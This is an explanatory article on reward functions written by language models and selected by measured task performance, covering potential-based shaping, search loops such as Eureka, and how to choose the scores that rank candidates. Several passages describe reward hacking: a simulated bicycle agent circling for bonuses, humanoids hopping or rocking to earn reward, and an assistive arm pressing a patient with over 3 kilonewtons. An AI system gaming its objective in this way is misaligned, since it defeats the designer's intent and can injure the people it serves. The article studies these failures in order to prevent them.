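# Reward functions written by language models and selected by measured task performance: methods and risks

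## Reward functions, shaping and the missing guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after every action, and the reward function is the rule that computes it. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train simulated and physical robots to walk, grasp and handle objects. They wrote the reward functions by hand for most of the field's history, but since about 2023, large language models have written some of them. The model writes the reward function as a short program, using a description of the task and the simulator's source code. An agent then trains with this function, and the model revises it based on the result.

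The question of how far a reward function can stand in for a task predates language models. Reinforcement learning has one exact answer, a 1999 theorem that covers a narrow class of rewards. The rewards that language models write usually fall outside that class.

### States, actions and return

At each time step the environment is in some state s. For a robot hand, the state might be the joint angles and the position and rotation of the object in its grip. The agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the reward function R gives the agent a number. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

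Training tries to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards from the present onward, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. It keeps the return, the discounted sum of rewards, finite when the task never ends, and it sets how far ahead the agent looks. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 20 at γ = 0.95. The value V(s) of a state under a given policy is the agent's expected return when it starts in s and follows that policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

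Rewards can be sparse or dense. A sparse reward is given only when something decisive happens, such as a vehicle arriving at its destination. It is easy to write and stays close to what the designer wants, but the agent learns nothing until it succeeds by chance. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents in a small grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. With a reward only at the goal, the agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes at the end of training. A dense reward is given along the way, for picking up the key or for each metre of progress, so the learning algorithm gets feedback from the first minutes. Adding such intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn is called reward shaping.

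### Reward, task score and intended task

Discussions of reward design often conflate three things that can differ. The reward function R is the program that computes the agent's reward at every step of training. The task score F, which many papers call fitness, is the measure researchers use to judge the trained policy. The intended task is what the designer wants done, including everything that neither R nor F expresses.

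*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the reward-writing system of that name, includes 20 tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, such as turning a cup by 180 degrees. In these tasks, the performance measure F is 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the reward R is a sum of several terms that change with every movement of the fingers. A person who wanted the cup turned would presumably also want it unbroken, but F doesn't measure that.

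If R fails to match F, an agent can earn a high reward but a low score, which anyone who checks the score will notice. A mismatch between F and the intended task is harder to detect because the score itself is faulty. For example, the benchmark study *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes an assistive robotics policy for scratching a patient's itch that did well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Researchers use the term reward hacking for both cases, in which an agent gains a high reward or a high score through behaviour that fails the intended task.

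### The reward design problem

The formal separation of R from F comes from work on animal motivation. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) observed that evolution selects animals for reproductive success, while the animal learns from internal signals such as hunger, pleasure and curiosity. They asked which internal signals would serve an animal best, and defined the optimal reward function as the one that maximises expected fitness when a given agent learns from it, averaged over the environments the agent may encounter.

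In the notation now common, the problem is to find the R that maximises

F(A(R))

where A is the training procedure and A(R) is the policy that comes out when A trains on R. Ma and colleagues use this form and add two conditions. R must be program code, and the designer may consult F only by submitting a policy and receiving its score. There is also a small change of meaning on the way. In the 2009 version F rates the agent's whole lifetime, including the clumsy early part, so a reward that speeds up learning gains directly. Ma and colleagues rate the policies that training produces.

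The definition does not require R to resemble F, and the first experiments showed that the best R may look quite different. In one of them, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned four numbers to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, and positive rewards for being fed. It therefore penalized a hungry agent by a further 0.04 for being thirsty, although F does not include thirst. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one had a similar thirst penalty.

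Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and dropped quickly at smaller or larger values. Some of the losing reward functions made relief from thirst so valuable that the agent drank far more often than it did under the winning function, and rarely ate. The search discarded these badly shaped rewards because their fitness was low, and the method has no other protection against bad shaping.

The formula includes the training procedure A, so a reward is good or bad for a particular learner. Singh and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the amount of random exploration separately for each reward function before comparing them, and a different reward function might have scored highest with a different learner. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe how a designer can use this dependence to partly make up for an agent's limited computing power, by giving the agent a reward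 that differs from the objective by which the designer judges it. For example, an agent that cannot plan far ahead does better when it is rewarded early for things that turn out to be useful later.

The formula scores the policy reached when training stops, not the policy that would be optimal under R. A reward function can therefore win the search even if its optimal policy is useless, as long as training ends before the agent finds that policy.

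### The theorem on potential-based shaping

Unrestricted shaping is risky even when each reward looks sensible. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the 1999 theorem, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point and collected the reward on the approaching half of each lap. In a second example, from Brown University course slides (2024), the designer adds a reward for a robot footballer getting the ball, and those rewards can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

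Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer picks any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. The new reward is the old one plus the discounted change in potential:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that R and R′ have the same optimal policies. For an altered reward of any kind, a preservation guarantee is a proof that every policy optimal under the altered reward is also optimal under R.

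The reason is a sum that collapses. Take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The added payments, with their discounts, come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on down the line. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as T grows, and the whole series adds up to −Φ(s₀). That number depends on where the agent started and on nothing that it did afterwards. So for every policy, good or bad,

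V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Shaping changes the value of every policy in a given state by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen's slides derive the same identity for the optimal policy in a different way, by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of its successors. They also include the corollary that a policy that falls short of the optimum by some amount under R′ falls short by the same amount under R. This matters in practice because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

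Implementations can go wrong at the end of an episode. If the episode ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and it varies with where and when the agent finished. The designer has to set the potential of the end state to zero to remove it.

Multiplying R by a positive constant also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

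The theorem does not guarantee that shaping speeds up learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without it whose initial Q-values come from Φ. The potential therefore works as a first guess about which states are valuable. If Φ equals the true optimal value, learning is easy, because the optimal value under R′ is then zero everywhere and the agent only needs to look one step ahead. A bad guess, such as a high potential in a dead end, draws the agent there until it has unlearned the error.

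The theorem also does not establish that R was right in the first place. It guarantees that R′ has the same optimal policies as R, so if R rewards the wrong thing, R′ does too.

### A corridor

A corridor of five cells illustrates the difference numerically. From left to right, the cells are A, B, C, D and the goal. The agent starts in A, four moves from the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.95. To encourage the agent to head towards the goal, the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 each time the agent enters B.

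An agent that walks straight to the goal collects the bonus on the first move and the prize on the fourth, for a return of 0.2 + 0.95³ = 1.06. An agent that moves back and forth between B and A forever never reaches the goal, but it collects the 0.2 bonus on every second move, starting with the first. Its return is 0.2/(1 − 0.95²) = 2.05, almost twice as much.

The loop stops being the better strategy when the bonus b falls below the value that satisfies b/(1 − γ²) = b + γ³, which is b = γ(1 − γ²), or about 0.093. Without doing this calculation, nobody could tell from reading the two programs that a bonus of 0.09 is harmless and a bonus of 0.10 breaks the reward. No such calculation exists for a robot simulator with dozens of state variables.

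If we replace the bonus with a potential of 0.2 in B and zero everywhere else, entering B adds 0.95 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.19 to the reward, and leaving it in either direction subtracts 0.2. The subtraction comes one move later, so its discounted value at the time of entry is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, and each cycle adds exactly zero.

| Behaviour | Goal reward only | Bonus of 0.2 for entering B | Potential of 0.2 in B |
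|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.86 | 1.06 | 0.86 |
| Once back to A, then to the goal | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| In and out of B for ever | 0 | 2.05 | 0 |

The potential column is identical to the first column because the agent starts in A, which has potential zero. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same contrast for robot control. Direct shaping adds the value of Φ to the reward at every step, while the potential-based form rewards improvement in Φ. If the agent in the corridor could stand still in B and the designer gave it 0.2 per step for being there, its return would approach 0.2/(1 − 0.95) = 4. Under the potential, it would lose 0.01 per step by standing still.

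In the middle row of the table, the agent does reach the goal. Suppose that episodes end after 20 moves and the agent can observe the clock. Under the plain bonus, its highest return is now 1.61, which it gets by going in and out of B for 16 moves and walking to the goal in the last four. If F records only whether the agent reached the goal in time, this policy gets the maximum score even though the reward is as faulty as before, so the score can no longer be used to detect the fault.

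### Why model-written rewards carry no guarantee

A language model that writes a reward function can combine the simulator's variables in any way that runs. The result is usually a weighted sum of terms, each of which scores the current state. Ma and colleagues give an example for a robot hand that has to bring an object to a target rotation. At every step, the reward is 0.5 times a term that approaches 1 as the object nears the target, plus 0.3 times a term for having a fingertip close to the object, minus 0.2 times a penalty for fast spinning. The first two terms are direct shaping. In a task whose episodes end on success, an agent could collect more reward from them by hovering just short of the target than by reaching it.

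The penalty has a different problem because it shrinks as the object spins faster. It applies when the object's angular velocity exceeds 0.5, and it equals e raised to the power −5 times the excess. At a velocity of 1.5 it is below one per cent of its maximum, so very fast spinning is barely penalized, although the variable's name suggests the opposite. Selecting by task score gives no reason to reject such a line as long as the hand still turns the object to the target.

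Wang and colleagues say that their model-written rewards carry no guarantee of leaving the optimal policy unchanged. The programs omit the discount correction that potential-based shaping needs, and some add terms such as penalties for standing still. A bonus given only once per episode stops the agent from looping endlessly to collect it, but can still change which route the agent prefers. A bonus given at every step is worse, since it can make a longer episode or a delayed finish worth more than prompt success.

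A more basic obstacle is that the theorem compares a new reward with an original one. In a system like Eureka, the model writes R from scratch, and the program does not include F, which plays the part of the original. R is therefore not built by adding a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to F. A language model can be asked to write a potential instead of a free-form reward, but most systems do not do this.

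Designers accept the missing guarantee partly because the alternative often fails outright. In the grid world with the key and the door, the success rate rose from 2.3% to 97.6% when a language model wrote a shaped reward and revised it after short trial runs. Another reason is that hand-written rewards rarely had a guarantee either. Ma and colleagues cite a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92% said they designed rewards by manual trial and error and 89% said the results were sub-optimal. Heuristic bonuses with hand-tuned sizes were already normal practice, and the language model mostly produces more of them in less time.

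The strongest reason to go beyond potential-based shaping comes from the reward design problem itself. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that such shaping leaves the problem unchanged and that the agent can eventually learn the shaping away. He wanted reward functions that define a new problem, closely related to the original but easier to solve. The thirst penalty in the food-and-water experiment does this for a learner with limited time. Potential-based shaping excludes rewards of this kind, so a designer who uses them has to rely on measurement instead of a guarantee. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the same trade-off as a range, from rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with the designer's intent to rewards that are well aligned but too sparse to learn from.

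That leaves the measured score as the only check, and its usefulness depends on how researchers choose F, how often they measure it, and how long they train before each measurement.

### The search loop and its ancestors

The measurement takes place inside a loop, here called reward search. A language model receives the task description and information about the environment, often its source code, and proposes one or more candidate rewards. The model does not see the hand-written reference reward that comes with a benchmark environment. Some systems first screen the candidates for coding errors or other obvious faults. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy under each remaining candidate. The system scores the policies with either a programmed F or a judge, meaning a person or a vision-language model that rates recordings of the behaviour. It returns the best candidate, or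 a few good ones, to the language model with a report on how training went, and the model writes the next round of candidates. Eureka follows this pattern and keeps only the highest-scoring candidate.

Most of the loop predates language models. Singh and colleagues ran it once, as an exhaustive search over their 3,240 candidates and another 54,000 in a second experiment, where the agent had to open boxes to get food and the best reward function rewarded opening them. They wanted to study where rewards come from. Niekum turned the search into a method, using PushGP, a genetic programming system that evolves small programs by variation and selection, to generate reward functions for the food-and-water grid. Given the same two inputs as the exhaustive search, hunger and thirst, PushGP found a better reward because it could use values between those that Singh and colleagues had tried. Adding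 up to four irrelevant random inputs slowed it only a little. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, a 2010 journal article by Niekum, Barto and Spector, covers the same subject. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, mentions related work by Elfwing and others, who used a genetic algorithm to find shaping rewards together with the settings of the learning algorithm. Later robotics work under the name AutoRL kept a hand-built reward template and used an outer optimiser to tune its weights against the task objective. None of these searches started with information about what the task meant. PushGP could discover that thirst mattered only through selection, whereas a language model can read in the task description that a thirsty agent cannot eat.

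## Choosing the score that decides which reward wins

A reward search keeps the candidate whose policy scores highest, so whoever chooses the task score F largely decides what the search will find. That choice comes before the language model writes any code. A program can compute F, or a judge can supply it by rating recordings of the policies one by one or comparing them in pairs. Some systems also have a person describe in words what is wrong. These options differ in the resources they require and in how much of the intended task they cover.

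### Programmed scores

A programmed score takes a few lines of code. The program can read exact positions, speeds and contact forces from the simulator, and it can rate thousands of policies without a person watching them. Most programmed scores are either success rates, as in Eureka's tasks for two robot hands, or physical quantities such as distance covered.

Small details in how a score is defined matter. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares reward searches on several robot benchmarks and gives the score for each. In Meta-World, a set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm, an episode counts as a success if it meets the success condition on at least one of its 500 steps. An arm that pushes a block across the target and out the other side can therefore score as well as one that leaves it there. In HumanoidBench, which simulates a humanoid robot, the score for walking is the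 mean forward speed as a fraction of 1 metre per second, capped at 1, and does not depend on how the robot uses its legs. In Assistax, a set of care tasks such as feeding a person or scratching an itch, the score is the share of steps on which the tool is at its target and the contact force meets a set condition.

Outside Meta-World, the searches in that comparison that use a programmed signal rank candidates by the reference reward instead of these scores. The reference reward usually consists of shaping terms. For walking in HumanoidBench, it multiplies terms for upright posture, forward speed close to the target and low control effort. When a search uses such a reward as F, all of the reward's faults affect how the search ranks candidates.

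In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object to programmed scores on principle. They argue that a designer who could write a good fitness measure for a task such as driving could write a good reward function just as easily, making the search unnecessary. This is plausible for driving, where even experienced drivers would struggle to turn good driving into a formula. It is less plausible for turning a cup by 180 degrees, because one line of code can check whether the cup has turned but is too sparse to make a good reward. A programmed F is useful when success is easy to recognise but hard to reach. Hazra and colleagues also wrote such scores themselves to compare methods. Their score for a running humanoid combines staying upright with a high average speed.

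### Ratings from a vision-language model

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the programmed score with a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. Their system, RDA, has the model split the instruction into subtasks. After training, RDA records K episodes of each policy, and the model rates every subtask in every recording between 0 and 1 and gives a reason. The score of a candidate reward is the plain average over the K recordings and J subtasks:

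F = (1/KJ) Σₖ Σⱼ sₖⱼ

where sₖⱼ is the rating of subtask j in recording k. The candidate with the highest average wins the round.

In one of their tasks, a humanoid robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka, which selected by success rate, produced a policy that threw the package. An early policy from RDA delivered the package every time, but by leaning its torso against the box. Because the success rate was already at its maximum, it gave no reason to search further. The vision-language model rated the subtask of placing both hands on the box at 0.5 and noted the weak hand contact. The next version of the reward scaled the reward for forward motion in proportion to the weaker of the robot's two hand contacts.

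Lee and colleagues also measured how well the final behaviour followed the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the package task, RDA's score rose from 0.30 to 0.68 during the search, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Averaged over four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, though RDA's success rate was slightly lower. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, rather than a person, produced these ratings from five videos per policy, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had guided the search. If both models make the same errors in judging behaviour, a policy that exploits those errors would do well in both the selection and the final evaluation.

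The average has its own weakness, because it can hide complete failure on one subtask. The package instruction broke down into seven subtasks. A policy that gets full marks on six of them and zero on the seventh averages 0.86, which beats a policy that gets 0.8 on all seven. If the seventh subtask is to keep the box on the ground, the search would select the policy that throws the box.

### Comparing policies in pairs

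Ratings vary with how strict the rater is. Asking raters to pick the better of two recordings removes some of that variation.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used comparisons to select racing agents for the video game Gran Turismo 7. Their instruction was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", and the search had no programmed score for that. In each round the system trained five agents and gave a vision-language model all ten possible pairs, with both video and driving data for each agent. It then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns every agent i a strength bᵢ so that the probability of i winning a comparison with j is

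P(i beats j) = e^bᵢ / (e^bᵢ + e^bⱼ)

The agent with the greatest strength won the round.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tested the judge by asking ten people who knew the game to label pairs from ten of these rounds. People agreed with each other in 78.5% of cases, and the model agreed with people in 74.1%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The model reached 71.5% with the driving data alone but only 63.0% with video alone, although the people had worked from video only. Its judgement therefore depended mainly on the driving data, and a search that gave it only video would have had a much weaker F.

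In REvolve, people make the comparisons. Ten evaluators per generation each watch 20 pairs of clips, 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better one or declare a tie. The system converts their choices into Elo ratings, the method that chess federations use to rank players. In the standard version, the expected result of A against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the current ratings. After each comparison, A's rating moves in proportion to the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss) and E. An unexpected win therefore moves the rating more than an expected one. In a final ranking of driving policies, a human driver ended at 1586 points and a policy trained on an expert's hand-written reward at 1397. By the formula, evaluators would prefer the human driver about 75% of the time.

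This method can cover qualities that nobody knows how to program, but it requires a lot of human attention. One search with seven generations and 200 comparisons per generation takes 1,400 comparisons. The ratings are also purely relative, so if all policies in the pool drive dangerously, one of them still comes first, and its rating doesn't show the problem. For the same reason, Hazra and colleagues could not compare ratings from separate searches, and plotted progress on their programmed scores instead.

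The search guided by people did better on those programmed scores than the same search guided by the scores, in all three test environments. This is weak evidence because each method was run with only two random seeds. The evaluators also ticked boxes to mark what they liked and what needed work, and the language model received this feedback, which may explain the gain instead of the preferences.

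### Written comments

A comment in plain language carries more information than a rating because it can name the fault. In the interactive variant of Text2Reward, an early reward-writing system, a person watches videos of the trained policy and types free-text feedback, which the language model uses to revise the reward. As *A Bird's-Eye View* describes it, the comments guide the revision but do not rank the versions, so the person has to notice if the new one is worse.

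Ma and colleagues tested written feedback in *Eureka* on a humanoid learning to run. A person's description of the desired behaviour and what to correct replaced Eureka's automatic report on training. The researchers then showed 20 people unfamiliar with the system two videos in random order, one of the policy trained with written feedback and one of the policy trained with the best reward from Eureka's automatic search. A large majority preferred the policy trained with written feedback, even though it ran a bit slower. Its gait was safer and more stable, as the feedback had requested.

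The experiment covers one task and one pair of policies, and people watching a video probably notice an unstable gait more readily than a small difference in speed. Even so, it directly shows people preferring the slower of two runners after an automatic search had optimised a programmed score.

The racing experiments give a rough idea of how much comments add to selection. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues ran three versions of their system ten times each. They counted a final agent as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the course than the worst of five agents trained with the reward function of GT Sophy, an existing superhuman racing agent. When the model selected each round's winner and a person commented on it, all ten agents were valid. When a language model wrote the comments instead, three were valid. When a person commented but each round had only one candidate, so nothing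 was selected, eight were valid. The person's comments mattered more than selection for keeping to the rules. But one of the researchers wrote all the human comments, so the result depends on a single expert who knew what the system was for.

### How selection magnifies an omission

Every one of these scores leaves something out, and a search that uses an incomplete score does more damage than a single hand-written reward would. Suppose a robot arm has to wipe a patient's forearm. Nine of ten candidate rewards produce a gentle policy that succeeds 80% of the time, and the tenth produces a forceful policy that succeeds 90% of the time. If F is the success rate and nobody measures force, the search selects the tenth reward.

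An engineer who writes a single reward gets the forceful policy one time in ten. A search that trains eight candidates and keeps the best gets it whenever at least one of the eight is forceful, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With 16 candidates the probability is 81%. With 80, the number in a full Eureka run of five rounds, it is above 99.9% if each candidate is an independent draw. But the language model writes later candidates by revising the current winner's reward, so the share of forceful policies is likely to grow once one has won a round.

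The effect depends on force helping the arm to succeed. If gentle and forceful policies succeeded equally often, the winner would be forceful one time in ten, regardless of the number of candidates. If force made success less likely, the search would filter out forceful policies. A designer can therefore identify dangerous omissions by asking which unmeasured behaviours could raise the score. In robotics, these often include pressing harder, moving faster and ending in an unstable position.

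Measuring force solves the problem only if the measurement has enough weight. Suppose the forceful policy hurts the patient in 30% of episodes, the gentle one never does, and the designer subtracts λ times this rate from the success rate. The forceful policy then scores 0.9 − 0.3λ, which is below the gentle policy's 0.8 only if λ is greater than one third. With a smaller weight, the search still picks the forceful policy, and the designer may believe that the score has prevented this.

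Joar Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking a formal definition in 2022. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, summarise it, reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward lowers the expected performance under the true reward. If F is the stand-in and F* the true objective, optimisation moves from a policy π to a policy π′ with

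F(π′) > F(π) and F*(π′) < F*(π)

Applying the definition to the invented example requires a value for a forceful success. Suppose a gentle success is worth 1. If a forceful one is worth 0.5, the true value falls from 0.80 to 0.45 as the score rises from 0.80 to 0.90, and this counts as hacking the score. If a forceful one is worth 0.95, the true value rises to 0.86, and this does not count as hacking. The true value stays the same if a forceful success is worth 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Nobody has written down F* in a real project, since a designer who had it would use it as F. Someone therefore has to judge whether the true value fell, usually by looking at what the policy does.

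This is narrower than the usual sense of the term, which doesn't require an earlier policy that did the task better.

### People's ratings against the benchmark score

*A Bird's-Eye View* (October 2026) includes a small experiment on how well benchmark scores match human judgement. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips, each showing one episode of a policy from a reward search. They rated completion (how fully the robot achieved the task) on a five-point scale. For most clips they also rated naturalness (how closely the behaviour matched how they expected the task to be done). They did not know which search method had produced each clip.

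The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's measure of the same episode, both rescaled from 0 to 1. The last column gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures rank the clips in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean completion rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
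| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

Agreement is good for the tabletop tasks, where anyone can see whether a drawer is open. The correlations are low for Assistax and HumanoidBench, for different reasons. In Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark because the arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, and they often could not tell from the camera's distance whether the tool touched its target. The program had that information. In HumanoidBench, the raters were much harsher than the benchmark because the robots collected reward for upright forward movement that neither rater would call walking or crawling. The benchmark measure in this row is the shipped reference reward, not the average speed.

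Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench clips earned more than 75% of the reference reward needed to count as a success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Because reinforcement learning is known for finding strange solutions, the researchers checked whether the training was at fault by writing two policies by hand. One hops while facing backwards and the other rocks in place, and both earn about as much reference reward as the learned policies. These behaviours therefore score highly under the reward itself, and any search that ranks by it can select them.

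The Assistax policy that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, also earned over 75% of the reference reward. The shipped reward includes terms for contact force, but it adds them to several other terms over a 1,000-step episode, so a brief spike can easily have little effect on the total. The policy did badly on a second measure that comes with Assistax, a reward meant to reflect human preferences, so recording both measures during the search would have warned researchers of a problem.

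The researchers also compared completion ratings from a vision-language model, Claude Opus 5, with the benchmark scores. For low-scoring policies, its ratings were about as close to the benchmark as the human raters' were. For high-scoring policies, its average deviation almost doubled to about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the human deviation stayed near 0.23. Such a judge may therefore be little help to a search that has to choose between a good policy and a very good one.

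Both of the study's raters helped write the paper and knew the experiment's purpose. Their ratings overlapped on only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.54. The HumanoidBench figures come from just two tasks, and the interval for Assistax is so wide that the true correlation could be zero or quite high. The researchers also picked the clips to cover a range of scores, so nine out of 67 is not an estimate of how often reward searches produce high-scoring, unnatural policies. The scripted policies are stronger evidence, since anyone can rerun them and their reward does not depend on the raters.

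### Whether an odd gait is a failure

One can fairly object that the robots met the benchmark's requirements. If the designer wanted a humanoid to travel at 1 metre per second and did not specify a style, a robot that flails its arms while doing so has succeeded, and the low naturalness ratings reflect only the raters' taste.

The ratings give this objection some support. The raters agreed less on naturalness than on completion, and they were highly confident in only 60% of their naturalness ratings for Meta-World and 47% for Assistax. Their completion ratings are not independent evidence either, because they had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the naturalness ratings across all benchmarks, and a strange gait may have lowered both. The objection holds for the robot that hops backwards if the designer wanted only speed.

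The robot that rocks in place covers no ground, so it would disappoint even a designer who cared only about speed. The arm that presses with 3 kilonewtons would hurt the patient, which is a fault whatever the designer prefers. Whether the flailing humanoids are acceptable depends on what was requested. Their tasks are called walk and crawl, and 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for HumanoidBench were the lowest possible. This suggests that most people who asked for walking would reject the result. A designer can settle the question in advance by writing down which aspects of the behaviour matter and checking whether F covers them.

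### Checks before the search

The designer can detect several of these faults before training a policy. The most direct check is to write a few policies meant to cheat the score. For a walking task, these might stand still, fall forwards, hop or rock in place. The designer runs them in the simulator and compares their scores with the score of a policy known to do the task properly. If a cheating policy comes close, F needs repair. This takes an afternoon at most for simple tasks, while a search with 80 candidates requires 80 training runs. But scripted cheats only test for faults the designer has thought of, and training may reveal others.

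The designer should also record force and damage separately from F, even if the task description does not mention them. The peak value matters more than the average, because an arm that is gentle for 999 steps can still injure someone on the last one. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 lists limits for different kinds of contact with people, and *A Bird's-Eye View* cites it for the severity of the scratching case. A hard limit is usually safer than a penalty, because a policy can't make up for exceeding it by succeeding more often. After seeing some racing agents gain an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues moved any agent that exceeded the limits on collisions or time off the course to last place. They applied these limits only in the final evaluation, but a search could apply the same rule before it ranks its candidates.

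If a judge replaces the programmed score, the designer has to check that the recordings show the outcome. In the benchmark study, the vision-language model at first rated clips even though the camera angle hid the relevant outcome. The researchers noticed the problem only when they watched the clips themselves, and they then rendered them again. The model received 20 frames per episode, which is one frame every 50 steps in an episode of 1,000 steps, so a short collision can fall between two frames. Contact force isn't visible in images, so the designer has to give it to the judge as a number.

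A short trial can test all of this. The designer collects clips whose outcomes are known from the simulator, including some from policies that are good but imperfect, and compares the judge's ratings with the known values. If people who watch the same clips can't tell the outcomes apart, a vision-language model probably can't either, and the search needs a different camera or a programmed measurement.

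## Writing candidate rewards and diagnosing the faulty ones

Once the designer has chosen a task score, the language model can start writing candidate rewards. The first drafts depend heavily on what information the model has about the simulator and how tightly its output is constrained. Three systems from 2023 handled this differently.

### What the model receives and returns

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the model the least freedom. They wrote the reward terms themselves and let the model fill in numbers. For a four-legged robot, the terms cover the height, tilt, heading and speed of the torso and the position of each foot. Each term penalises the gap between a measured quantity and its target:

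R = −Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − ψᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the measured quantity, ψᵢ its target and wᵢ its weight. Yu and colleagues chose default weights that gave the terms about the same size. The model sets the targets and can switch a term off by setting its weight to zero.

The model first describes the motion in words by filling in a template, then turns the description into function calls that set the targets. To help with requests such as standing on two feet, the prompt includes the torso's height, which is about 0.3 metres on all fours and 0.65 metres upright. If the target height is 0.65 metres and its weight is 1, a robot that stays on all fours loses 0.35², or about 0.12, of reward at every step. When the researchers left out the verbal description, the model often wrote a reward for an open drawer but not for bringing the robot's hand to the handle.

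This system uses a planner rather than a trained policy. At every control step, the planner searches for the best next actions under the reward, so a user can watch the motion and correct it immediately. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the model called ready-made movement skills. But the model can only specify behavior covered by prepared reward terms, and the format does not support rewards that change over time.

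In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) let the model write the whole reward function. Their prompt describes the environment as a set of short Python classes, with a comment explaining each variable. An object, for example, has a position, a velocity and a test for whether it is at rest. The prompt also lists the usual parts of a reward for handling objects, such as the distance from gripper to object and a penalty for large actions. In one version, the system searches a library of verified reward programs, excluding the expert's program for the current task, and adds the program for the most similar task as an example.

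Eureka gives the model parts of the simulator's source code instead of such a summary. A script extracts the code that defines the state and action variables, leaving out any existing reward code. Ma and colleagues add only generic advice on reward design and formatting. The model must return a Python function that outputs the total reward and a dictionary of its components. Eureka later uses the dictionary to report how each component changed during training.

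| | Language to Rewards | Text2Reward | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model receives | Motion template and a list of permitted functions | Short Python description of the environment, hints, sometimes an example | Extracts from the simulator's source code, generic advice |
| Model returns | Targets for prepared terms | A function that gives one number per step | A function that gives the total and each component |
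| People prepare | Template, terms and weights for each type of robot | A description of each environment | Very little if the source code is available |

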